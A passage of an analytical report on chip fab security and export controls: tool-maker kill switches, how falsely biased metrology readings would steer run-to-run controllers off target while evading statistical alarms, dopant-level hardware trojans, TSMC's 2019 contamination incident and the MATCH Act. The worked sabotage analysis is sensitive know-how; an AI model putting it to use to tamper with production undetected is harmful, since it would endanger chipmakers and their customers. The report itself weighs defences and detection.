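| Yutong buses | Access to the battery and power system | Yes | Ruter's test, which Yutong disputes; no reported shutdown |

Tractors and buses can have their own mobile connections, which their owners may know little about. A fab, by contrast, controls the connection to its tools and can cut it, so the tractor and bus cases are weaker evidence about an occupied fab than they might seem.

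The Newag locks are more relevant because they would have worked on a train with no outside data link, just as an expiring key would work on an isolated fab tool. They make a lock of this kind on a fab tool more plausible, but they are not evidence that any tool has one.

Newag's false alarms show the risk of a timer in peacetime. Fabs sometimes leave tools idle when demand is low. A lock that used idleness as a sign of seizure could stop a tool just as the fab needed it again, and the customer would then have good reason to investigate.

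The commercial motives differ too. Newag stood to gain if operators could not use cheaper workshops. Tool makers also earn a lot from service, but a lock against rival repairers would help them most on older tools that other companies can maintain. ASML has no such rivals in EUV, so a lock there would more likely serve a government that wanted to stop an enemy from using the machines.

A fab could copy Ruter's approach and record everything a tool sends and receives. This would reveal an undeclared connection, but not a dormant lock that never communicates. To find such a lock, engineers would have to read the code, as Dragon Sector did. An EUV machine has so much code that they wouldn't want to read it without a specific suspicion. They might also face the same legal threats as Dragon Sector if their contract with the tool maker forbids reverse engineering.

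None of these incidents was a remote shutdown by a tool maker, but that is only weak evidence that one has never happened, because the public might not hear about it. The tool maker would want to protect its reputation, and the fab might not want its customers to worry about deliveries. TSMC would not say whose tool had brought in a virus, even though it had to explain the outbreak to investors.

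## Whether access to a tool could alter the chips it makes

A fab notices a stopped tool within minutes. If a tool kept running but made slightly faulty chips, the fab might take weeks to notice and could ship some of them in the meantime. There appears to be no public case of anyone deliberately altering chips through a production tool, so the evidence comes from the mathematics of process control, research on tampered chips and an expensive accident at TSMC.

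METI's *OT Security Guidelines for Semiconductor Device Factories* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry, focuses on fabs' need to protect production, confidential information and chip quality from cyberattack. It advises fabs to prepare for state-backed attackers, the most capable kind. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data from IP Protection to Vendor Governance* lists altered processes and unsound products among the possible results of compromised fab data.

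### Lower yield, early wear-out and hidden functions

Lower yield is the easiest outcome to cause. An attacker would need to know little about the chip, because a large enough error in almost any critical setting would reduce yield. The fab would lose money and its customers would wait longer, much as they would in a partial shutdown. But fabs count their working chips, so they would soon notice that something was wrong.

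Early wear-out is harder to cause and to notice. The chips pass their tests, then fail after months or a few years instead of lasting ten years or more. By then a customer may have installed thousands of them. The attacker would need an error large enough to shorten the chips' lives but too small to show up in the tests.

A hidden function, which security researchers call a hardware trojan, is a change that makes the chip do something its designer did not intend. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues describe its two usual parts in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. A trigger waits for a rare condition, and a payload then does the harm, for example by leaking secret data or stopping the chip. Only a hidden function would let an attacker choose what happens and when, but the attacker would need to know where the chip's sensitive circuits are.

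### What each kind of tool can change

A lithography tool, or scanner, sets the light dose, focus and alignment of each exposure. The wrong dose makes lines too wide or too narrow, poor focus blurs them, and poor alignment shifts one layer out of line with the one below. The shapes come from the mask, which the scanner prints many times across each wafer. Someone who controlled the scanner could therefore distort every copy of the circuit, but could not freely add a transistor or wire that the mask does not contain.

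Etch tools remove material from the wafer, and deposition tools add it. Their settings affect the width and depth of features, and the thickness and purity of films. Both kinds of tool treat the whole wafer at once, so they cannot be used to target a single circuit. An ion implanter, which fires atoms into the silicon to set its electrical properties, has a similar limit. Its settings determine how many atoms go in and how deep, but the patterned resist determines where they go.

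Metrology tools measure the wafer without shaping it, and the fab's engineers and software use those measurements to judge the wafer and the process. A false reading can lead the fab to adjust a good process until it is wrong, or to accept a bad wafer.

The table gives the likely effects of altering each kind of tool. These are judgements based on how the tools work, since nobody has published tests of such an attack.

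| Tool | What it controls | Lower yield | Early wear-out | Hidden function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Dose, focus and alignment | Yes | Possible, if lines become too thin or too close together | Not without a changed mask |
| Etch | Width and depth of features | Yes | Possible, for the same reason | Not without a changed mask |
| Deposition | Thickness and quality of films | Yes | Possible, through weak insulation or poor metal | Not without a changed mask |
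| Metrology | Readings used to correct other tools | Yes | Possible, through a false correction | No, though false readings could help to conceal a change |

Mask-making is an exception, because whoever controlled the machines or software at this stage would have a more direct way to change a circuit. METI treats it as a separate stage of production and notes that it uses confidential design information. A tool maker can have a role here too, since ASML sells software that adjusts mask patterns so that they print accurately. But a fab would usually run this software on its own computers, and it could compare the mask data with the customer's original design.

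### How a biased measurement moves a process

False readings are the easiest kind of alteration to analyse, because fabs often use readings to correct their tools automatically. After a tool processes a batch of wafers, called a lot and usually containing 25, the fab measures some of them and adjusts the recipe for the next lot. Engineers call this run-to-run control. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) gives the equations for one of the most common methods, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

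Suppose a fab wants to print lines of width *T*. The true width is *Y* = *gu* + *a*, where *u* is a setting such as the light dose, *g* is how much the width changes with each unit of *u*, and *a* is an offset that drifts as the tool ages. The controller keeps an estimate of the offset, *â*, and sets *u* = (*T* − *â*)/*g* for the next lot. After the fab measures that lot, the controller updates its estimate:

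*â*(new) = λ(*Y* − *gu*) + (1 − λ)*â*

The weight λ is a number between zero and one. If the readings are correct, the controller removes a fraction λ of the remaining error after each lot. With a high λ, the controller corrects errors quickly but also reacts more to random noise.

Now suppose the metrology tool reports every line as wider than it is by an amount *b*. The controller receives *Y* + *b* instead of *Y* and cannot tell the difference. It narrows the lines until the reported width equals *T*, which leaves the true width at *T* − *b*. If the process was on target to begin with, the true width after *n* corrections is:

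*T* − *b*[1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ]

If the bias is 0.5 nanometres and λ is 0.3, about 97% of the shift (1 − 0.7¹⁰) is present after ten lots.

| Corrections made | True error (nm) | Error the fab sees (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| 5 | −0.42 | +0.08 |
| 10 | −0.49 | +0.01 |

The reported error shrinks as the true error grows, so an engineer who looked at the chart afterwards would see a brief disturbance that the controller appeared to have fixed.

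Some controllers would move faster. *Tensor-based process control and monitoring for semiconductor manufacturing with unstable disturbances* (2024) uses a λ of 0.5 in a lithography example, and at that setting 97% of the shift would be present after five lots. But a fab would not want to give up automatic correction, because errors in the same example were less than half as large with the controller as without it.

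The shift would often be slower in a real fab. Ai and colleagues, who studied late measurements rather than false ones, describe fab measurements as often slow, inconsistent or skipped by operators, and a delay would postpone the shift. The speed would also differ if the fab's model of the tool were slightly wrong. In both cases the true width would still settle at *T* − *b*, as long as the controller remained stable.

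Half a nanometre is about the width of two silicon atoms. A bias that small might do no harm on a layer with room for error, but it could matter on a critical layer where other small errors had already used up most of the allowance. A larger bias would do more damage, but it would also cause a bigger disturbance at the start, which the fab would be more likely to investigate. If the bias grew slowly, as it might in a tool drifting out of calibration, the change would be harder to notice.

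Biased measurements could spread between foundries more easily than a changed recipe, which an attacker would have to adapt to each foundry's process. Biasing a reading requires less knowledge because each fab's own controller would make the change. If a metrology company sent the same faulty update to several customers, every fab that installed it and used those readings for automatic correction could shift its process off target by a similar amount, though the damage would vary with each fab's margins. Because KLA dominates metrology, even an accidental error in its software could reach many fabs.

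### Research on false data in factories

Researchers have studied false readings in many industries, but apparently no study from 2025 or 2026 tests their effect on process control in a chip fab. The closest recent work concerns chemical plants. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes these plants as sensitive to false data because they rely on sensor feedback, and adds that newer data-based control methods increase that reliance. Both points apply to fabs too, but results from a chemical plant can't be used to estimate how much yield a fab might lose.

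*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (Mahesh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why a metrology attack could be hard to trace. It examines a machine at Texas A&M University that both prints and mills metal parts. The machine's inner control loop keeps settings such as position and laser power at the values in the instructions. An outer loop observes the process and changes the instructions, so false data in the outer loop gives the inner loop the wrong target.

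A fab works similarly. An etch tool uses its sensors to keep the gas pressure at the value in the recipe, while the fab uses metrology readings to adjust the recipe itself. If those readings were wrong, the fab could introduce an error into the recipe, and the etch tool would follow it exactly while its own logs looked normal.

Errors can also travel from one production step to the next. *GLHAD* (2023) gives the example of a car factory, where an attack on a machining stage changes the size of a part and spoils the finished product. The paper proposes a method for detecting such attacks and finding the stage where they began, without training on examples of earlier attacks. This would be useful in a fab, where a wafer passes through hundreds of steps and there are no known attacks to learn from. But the method is designed for multi-stage factories in general, and its accuracy in a fab is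 unknown.

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) cites another detection method, called physical watermarking. The control system makes small random changes to its commands and checks that the sensors register them. This can expose an attacker who replays old readings. It would not expose the constant bias in the worked example, because readings that were always half a nanometre too high would still rise and fall with the commands.

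### Chips that pass their tests and wear out early

The idea of shortening a chip's life by sabotaging its production dates from at least 2009, when *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues) considered four ways in which chips age. In electromigration, current gradually moves the metal atoms in a wire until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. In oxide breakdown, a conducting path forms through the insulator under a transistor's gate. The other two, hot carrier injection and negative bias temperature instability, create defects in or near that insulator and make the transistor switch more slowly.

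The paper's argument is that lifespan can depend exponentially on the quality of the material. For electromigration, it gives the median time to failure as:

*A* *j*⁻ⁿ exp(*E*/*kT*)

Here *j* is the current density, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *E* is the energy needed to start atoms moving, and it depends partly on the metal's grain structure and purity. *A* and *n* depend on the metal and how the fab made the wire. At 100°C, *kT* is about 0.032 electronvolts. If *E* fell from 1.00 to 0.95 electronvolts and nothing else changed, the median life would fall by a factor of almost five, from ten years to about two.

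Normal production tests might miss this because they check only whether a chip works. Shiyanovskii and colleagues note that even accelerated ageing tests take days, which is too long to run them on every chip. They imagine the saboteur as a process engineer inside the foundry who understands how each setting affects the chip's lifespan.

The paper is not based on any real or simulated altered chips, and it leaves the simulations for future work. Its claim that altered chips would perform as well as normal ones in any test after production is therefore unproven. The claim also seems too strong, because a film thin enough to fail early might show up in a thickness measurement, and a fab can also run ageing tests on a sample of chips.

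A tool maker would know a lot about how its tool affects a film, but less about how much margin a particular foundry had left. It could guess the margin from data it saw during service, or from problems it had helped other customers solve. A change based on a bad guess would either have no effect or lower the yield enough for the fab to notice.

### Hidden functions and the access they require

*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes trojans that add no transistors or wires to a chip. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to make regions of silicon conduct with either positive or negative charge. By swapping the two types in parts of a few existing transistors, the researchers could make a circuit always give the same output. The metal wiring would look unchanged under a microscope. They considered sabotage that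 only shortens a chip's lifespan to be of limited use, because the attacker could not predict when the chips would fail.

They applied this to a design based on Intel's random-number generator, which computers use to create encryption keys. The generator should produce 128-bit numbers that nobody can predict. The trojan fixed part of the generator's internal state, so an attacker would have only *n* unknown bits to guess. If *n* were 32, a computer could search all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The altered design still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of tests for random numbers.

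The attack described by Becker and colleagues is good evidence that a small physical change can defeat a chip's security while the chip still passes its tests. But the attacker has to change the dopant masks, and the paper assumes a dishonest foundry that can do so. Someone with access only to an implanter could alter the strength of the doping across the wafer, but could not choose which transistors' doping to reverse.

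Knechtel and colleagues also placed the attacker inside the foundry. Their 2025 paper describes a contest using layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to leave no room for a trojan, and three specialists tried to insert one. The defenders worked for about 3,240 hours and the attackers for about 1,080. Even the best-defended layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

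The attackers in the contest had the full layout files, the library of standard components and the timing limits, and they knew which circuits held sensitive data. A scanner maker would not normally have any of this for a customer's chip. The contest also took place on computers, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to prove that rogue engineers could insert a trojan without disturbing tightly scheduled and carefully checked production.

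### Searching a finished chip for changes

A chip designer who suspects tampering can compare the finished chip with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips from different generations. They removed silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. They then used software to check the images against the design file for changes to logic cells, the small blocks of transistors that carry out basic operations.

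Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the researchers altered design files because they could not easily alter finished chips. One team made ten changes for each of four chips. The other team searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were, and found 37 of the 40.

| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unchanged cells wrongly flagged | Imaging time |
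|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The search found every added cell, even on the newest chip, so an attacker who added circuits would risk discovery by anyone willing to destroy a chip to examine it. Replaced cells were harder to see on the 28-nanometre chip, where someone would have had to check 367 flagged cells to find the seven real changes. Dust and debris caused some false alarms, and the researchers expected better microscopes and software to help.

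Size is a bigger obstacle for a modern AI processor. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was less than one square millimetre. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800-square-millimetre chip, and a more advanced chip would have smaller features. Faster equipment could greatly reduce that time, but routinely checking many chips would still be expensive.

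The method compares the shapes of cells and the connections inside them, so it would probably also miss other alterations, such as a dopant change, a weak insulator or metal that will fail early.

The table compares what each study assumed about the attacker.

| Study | Assumed attacker | What the attacker changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiyanovskii and colleagues | A process engineer in the foundry | Process settings | Early wear-out |
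| Becker and colleagues | A dishonest foundry | Dopant masks | Hidden function |
| Puschner and colleagues | A dishonest fab, or someone who intercepts chips in transport | Logic cells | Hidden function |
| Knechtel and colleagues | Attackers in the foundry with the layout files | The layout, just before production | Hidden function |

None of these studies assumes a dishonest tool maker. The process changes that Shiyanovskii and colleagues describe come closest to what a tool maker could do, because they involve settings that its tools control. The research on hidden functions is mainly a reason to worry about foundries and mask-makers.

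### The checks an altered wafer would have to pass

A fab would have several chances to catch an alteration, starting with a second measuring tool. In the worked example, an accurate second tool would show that the lines were half a nanometre too narrow. Random noise might hide this in a single lot, but averaging over many lots would reveal it. If the difference between the two tools normally varied by 0.5 nanometres from lot to lot, the average over 25 lots would be uncertain by only 0.1 nanometres, small enough to make the bias clear.

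The check works only if the second tool is independent. Two machines from the same company could run the same faulty software. Engineers also adjust measuring tools to agree with each other, and could mistakenly adjust the accurate tool to match the faulty one.

Fabs also watch for readings outside statistical limits, often set at three standard deviations from the average. When a process is working normally, about one reading in 370 falls outside these limits by chance. If the readings normally had a standard deviation of 0.2 nanometres, the limits would be 0.6 nanometres from the average, and the first biased reading of 0.5 would not trigger an alarm. After that, the reported error would only get smaller.

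The controller's own settings would be more informative, because the controller would have to change the dose and keep it changed to hold the reported width on target. An engineer who tracked the dose as well as the width could see the change but might attribute it to normal drift.

In METI's model of a fab, statistical monitoring runs in a factory-wide system, separate from the tools. Someone who took over one tool would not automatically control the monitoring system's alarms, but the system would still depend on data from that tool.

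Electrical tests are a better check because they do not rely on metrology readings. Fabs build small test circuits beside the chips and measure properties such as a wire's resistance or the voltage at which a transistor switches on. A wire that is too narrow has a higher resistance, even if the metrology tool recorded its width as correct.

The main weakness of electrical tests is that they come late. If a hypothetical fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and an error in an early layer does not show up for 30 days, 30,000 wafers could have the same fault. At Castellano's price for a 3-nanometre wafer, that is about $650 million worth of wafers. Because of this risk, fabs do not rely on electrical tests alone.

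Finally, the customer or a testing company checks the finished chips. These tests are good at finding ordinary faults but poor at finding trojans. Becker and colleagues explain that testers do not know what a trojan's circuits look like, so they cannot design tests to cover them.

Detecting early wear-out requires ageing tests on a sample of chips. If 1% of chips are weak and a customer tests 20 from one lot, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a weak one. Testing 20 from each of ten such lots raises the chance to 87%. A continuing alteration is therefore much easier to catch than one that affects a single lot, assuming the ageing test makes the weak chips fail.

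Even then, the customer might not suspect sabotage. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) notes that early failures could also come from recycled chips sold as new, or from defective chips that a foundry shipped without permission. The paper proposes combining records from design, production and testing to find the cause. This would help only if the records were accurate, so a fab would have to protect its metrology data from the same attacker.

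### TSMC's contaminated photoresist, 2019

An accident at TSMC in January 2019 tested many of these checks. A supplier delivered a batch of photoresist in which one component had been treated abnormally. This created an unwanted polymer that affected 12- and 16-nanometre wafers at Fab 14B in Tainan. TSMC (2019) said it detected the problem only when the wafers' yield deviated from normal.

TSMC discovered the problem on 19 January. According to the Taipei Times (2019), the supplier had worked with TSMC for years and had a good record. TSMC stopped using the photoresist and told the affected customers. It still expected to meet its revenue target for the quarter, because it thought it could replace most of the lost wafers in time.

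The damage was much greater than the first reports suggested. Chang and Hsu (2019), in *Sub standard raw materials responsible for low yield rate*, reported that more than 10,000 wafers were affected. On 15 February, nearly four weeks after the discovery, TSMC announced that it would scrap more wafers than first planned, cutting the quarter's revenue by about $550 million. It expected to recover about the same amount in the next quarter by making replacements.

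TSMC did not publish the final number of wafers, but it can be roughly estimated from their price. Huachuang Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated at the time that a 16-nanometre wafer cost $6,000 to $8,000. At that price, $550 million would buy about 69,000 to 92,000 wafers. A rumoured figure of 90,000, which the broker had dismissed as too high, may therefore have been more accurate than the early figure of 10,000.

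TSMC has not said when it first used the batch, so it is not publicly known how long the contamination went unnoticed. It could have been days or weeks. The number of wafers is a poor guide, because Fab 14B might have used the same photoresist on several layers, and one batch could then have reached wafers at many stages of production at once.

Huachuang Securities also reported that the fab could not see the flaw during production and confirmed it only with electrical tests afterwards. This is second-hand, but it fits TSMC's statement that a fall in yield revealed the problem. The early checks missed the fault, which affected tens of thousands of wafers before a later check caught it.

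TSMC said it scrapped the additional wafers to ensure the quality of what it delivered. It may have been worried that some chips would work at first and fail later, though it did not say so. If so, once TSMC knew something was wrong with the process, it was willing to destroy chips that might have passed their tests. Someone trying to make chips wear out early would have to keep the chipmaker from suspecting a problem with the process.

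The accident, for which TSMC finally booked a loss of roughly $110 million, is evidence that a leading fab can miss a change in its process long enough to spoil more than 10,000 wafers. It is weaker evidence that a saboteur could get faulty chips to customers, because the contamination lowered the yield and TSMC found the problem. A deliberate change that did not affect the yield would be harder to notice, but also much harder to design.

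Afterwards, TSMC tightened its tests on incoming materials and its quality certification of suppliers. In TSMC's *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company had also improved its monitoring on and off the production line. More monitoring would help catch another bad chemical or a tool that had drifted. It would help against false readings only if some of the new measurements came from instruments without the same fault.

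## What home governments can order tool makers to do

A tool maker's home government can forbid it to sell tools to a particular fab, and can usually forbid it to service them too. It is much less clear whether the government can make the company disable a tool. Export laws work by prohibition. A government requires a licence for a shipment or a repair and then refuses to grant it, so the company complies by doing nothing. An order to disable a tool would require the company to act against its own customer.

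### US rules on parts, software and people

The US Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical know-how as well as goods, so a spare part or a software update can need a licence, just as a whole tool does. When the department puts a company on the Entity List, as it did with Fujian Jinhua, the licence requirement usually applies to everything the regulations cover.

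The department also claims authority over some tools made abroad. Under its "de minimis" rule, a foreign product comes under US control if restricted American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for products going to China. In 2023, the department cut that share to zero for certain DUV tools bound for advanced fabs, unless the exporting country already controlled the same tools. The foreign direct product rule can also cover products made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

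The department has mostly avoided using these powers against close allies. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a pattern in which the United States tightens its own rules first and gives both countries time to follow.

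American citizens, residents and companies also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. This rule, introduced in October 2022, led tool makers to pull American staff out of Chinese fabs. A year later, the department exempted people working for companies based in the United States or in close allies, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML therefore no longer needs a licence just because of nationality, and the rule now gives Washington little power over the company.

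### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Netherlands has indirectly controlled servicing since 1 September 2023. The Dutch licence requirement covers tools and their specially designed parts, software and technology, so a company that needs any of these for a repair abroad must apply for a licence, according to a written exchange between an MP and the trade minister of the time (Dassen and Klever, 2024). On 7 September 2024, the government extended the requirement to older lithography tools.

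Dutch export controls may not cover an engineer already in China who cleans a tool or fits a part from local stock, because the engineer might not be exporting anything new from the Netherlands. Remote support is easier to control because EU law treats sending software or technology electronically as an export.

Klever pointed out that a licence requirement is not a ban. Dutch officials consider the goods, the stated use and the customer in each application, and give security interests priority over commercial ones. The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, sets the legal framework. But national governments make the decisions, and the European Commission only helps them coordinate.

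Japan has a similar system under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list of goods that need an export licence. The act also covers transfers of controlled technology, so the government can restrict technical help from Tokyo Electron as well as sales of its tools.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would stop the United States from waiting indefinitely for its allies. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on 13 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Congressman Michael Baumgartner offered in June, would add a House version to the annual defence bill.

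Under both texts, US officials would first list the tools that China cannot make well enough or in large enough numbers, along with the fabs to restrict. They would then ask other countries that make those tools to adopt matching controls. If a country did not do so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would impose controls directly on that country's companies. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also targets, but the dispute is almost entirely about China.

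| Provision | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Tools covered at a minimum | All tools that already need a US licence, all immersion DUV tools, and some etch and deposition tools | Two categories of the US control list, and some lithography tools from a third |
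| Fabs covered | Chinese-owned advanced fabs, and all sites of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei and Chinese tool makers | Advanced fabs in China, sites of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT that the US already restricts, and sites of Chinese tool makers |
| Sales of tools and parts to those fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing in those fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
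| Expiry | None | After five years |

A presumption of denial means officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. For servicing, the House text specifies only a licence requirement, which would leave officials freer to approve repairs. However, it also requires them to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". The phrase directly follows a clause about the presumption of denial for exports, so a strict official could apply the presumption to servicing too.

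Both versions define servicing in almost the same way. It covers work done in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and "process adjustments". A tool maker therefore could not avoid the law by bringing its engineers home and continuing to help customers through secureWISE.

The bill would also cover foreign tools with any American content, and even those containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which almost all modern tools have. Read literally, the House text would require a US licence to service any maker's tools in the listed fabs if even one ally failed to cooperate, although the department could later lift the controls for countries that had complied.

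Under the House text, the Commerce Department would send the heads of foreign tool makers letters setting out their obligations and the penalties. ChinaTalk lists fines, loss of access to American technology and seizure of assets among the possible consequences if ASML or Tokyo Electron kept servicing tools in violation of the rules.

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027 under the Senate version and 28 August under the House version. Extensions could move these dates to 28 August and 27 October, respectively. A Chinese fab would therefore have at least five months to stock up on parts before any US controls on allied companies began. Under both versions, officials seeking an extension would have to report to Congress on what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

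Neither version is aimed at the leading foundries outside China. Both also exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, which would include those of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The sponsors argue that US controls achieve little if a Chinese fab can buy a similar tool from an ally. In the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Congressman Bill Huizenga accuses China of using American and allied tools to modernise its military. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds the commercial argument that American and allied companies should face the same rules. The House text also reflects this argument, since it would forbid officials to extend the deadline in a way that harmed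 American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, thinks Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years if tool makers stopped servicing them. That is possible, but YMTC and other Chinese fabs stayed in business after American tool makers withdrew in 2022, so the forecast needs more evidence than the group offers.

The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill would apply American law to a Dutch company's business outside the United States. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told MPs on 12 May 2026 that each country is responsible for its own export controls. He warned that the bill could reduce chip-equipment companies' sales and weaken their market position. The prime minister and two other ministers had made the same points in the United States during a visit by the Dutch king and queen.

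MPs also asked whether a ban on servicing would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma did not answer this directly in May or in his written reply of 15 June. A contract may excuse a supplier when the law requires it to stop work, but ASML could find it harder to defend itself if the customer's courts did not recognise the authority of the government that gave the order.

The June answers also describe a Chinese decree against foreign extraterritorial laws. It allows China to take countermeasures and to list foreign organisations and people who help apply such laws. ASML could be punished in China for obeying the United States, or lose access to American technology for continuing to service Chinese fabs. Sjoerdsma said European law has ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial measures, but he would not speculate about using them against the MATCH Act.

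The two governments' positions are closer than this dispute suggests. The Netherlands shares the American security concerns and already requires licences for much of the same equipment. Dutch policy treats all countries alike and considers each application separately, so a published rule that officials should normally refuse licences for China would be a significant change. But the bill also allows other policies with "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could probably satisfy it by quietly refusing enough licences, without copying the American wording.

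The Dutch government took a harder position in the autumn. In November, it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami.

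ASML argues that if it were banned from servicing the machines, others would repair them and it would lose its influence over them. ASML would also lose money. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The MATCH Act's sponsors tried to attach it to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported on 15 July that the main package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the act, along with two bills to restrict or track exports of AI chips. Beijing objected within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

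In August, Semafor reported that the White House also opposed the three bills, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in the final defence bill. Support grew in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on a "developing consensus" in favour of limiting chip exports to China. The scandal helped every China measure in the package, although it had nothing to do with ASML's servicing.

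On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah cited people familiar with the talks who said that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed.

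Al-Eqtisadiah also reported that the revised servicing provision would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to maintain restricted tools, instead of banning that work outright. This is close to the House text. The size of the concession depends on how many licences officials grant, and it would be small if they apply a presumption of denial.

As of 4 December, Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill. The president would then have to sign it, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. The final wording could therefore differ from both versions in the table.

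### Whether US parts give Washington more say than The Hague

ASML's tools depend on American parts, and the MATCH Act would deliberately exploit this. The House text names DUV light sources, optics and lasers among the components that officials must consider for control. If the Commerce Department could not control a Dutch tool directly, it could restrict what ASML did with the tool's American components, such as light sources from Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary. The department might, for example, let Cymer ship light sources to the Netherlands only if ASML stopped servicing certain Chinese fabs.

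This would be hard for ASML to resist. It could not quickly replace Cymer, and it has important customers in the United States, including Intel and Micron. The US government could therefore do ASML more commercial damage than the Dutch government would want to.

A complete cut-off is a less believable threat, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would stop receiving lithography tools too. The US would damage its own supply of advanced chips to punish a company in an allied country. A narrow condition about particular Chinese fabs would do the US much less harm, so ASML would have more reason to take it seriously.

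The Dutch government has direct legal authority over ASML's headquarters and over what the company exports from the Netherlands, so it can stop a shipment even if the US has approved it. If the Dutch government approves a shipment that the US opposes, the US can make it very costly for ASML to go ahead. In practice, either government can block a sale or a repair, and neither can easily force one through against the other's wishes.

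The claim that American parts give the US more say is therefore plausible for stopping sales and service. The Dutch have tightened their controls several times since the US began asking them to, although Klever insisted that the Netherlands makes its own decisions. The claim is much weaker for disabling a tool. Control over light sources might help the US put pressure on ASML, but a shut-off would probably need the company's own software and engineers, and the Dutch government has the clearest authority over those.

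The US is the home government of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, so it can restrict them directly, without relying on the US components in their tools. These companies supply most of the world's etch, deposition and measuring tools. A single US order could in principle stop them from servicing TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all at once. No current rule does this, and one is hard to imagine outside a war or the occupation of a fab. But US export law does not limit such controls to China, so the protection for allied chipmakers is mainly political.

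### Nexperia and Dutch emergency powers

The Dutch government has used a stronger power than export licensing on at least one chip company. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. He worried that poor management could cause Europe to lose important technology and leave it without Nexperia's chips in an emergency.

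For up to a year, the minister could block or reverse company decisions that threatened those interests, while normal production continued. A week later, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive in a separate case that other executives had brought.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers warned of shortages. On 19 November, after talks with Chinese officials, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted seven weeks.

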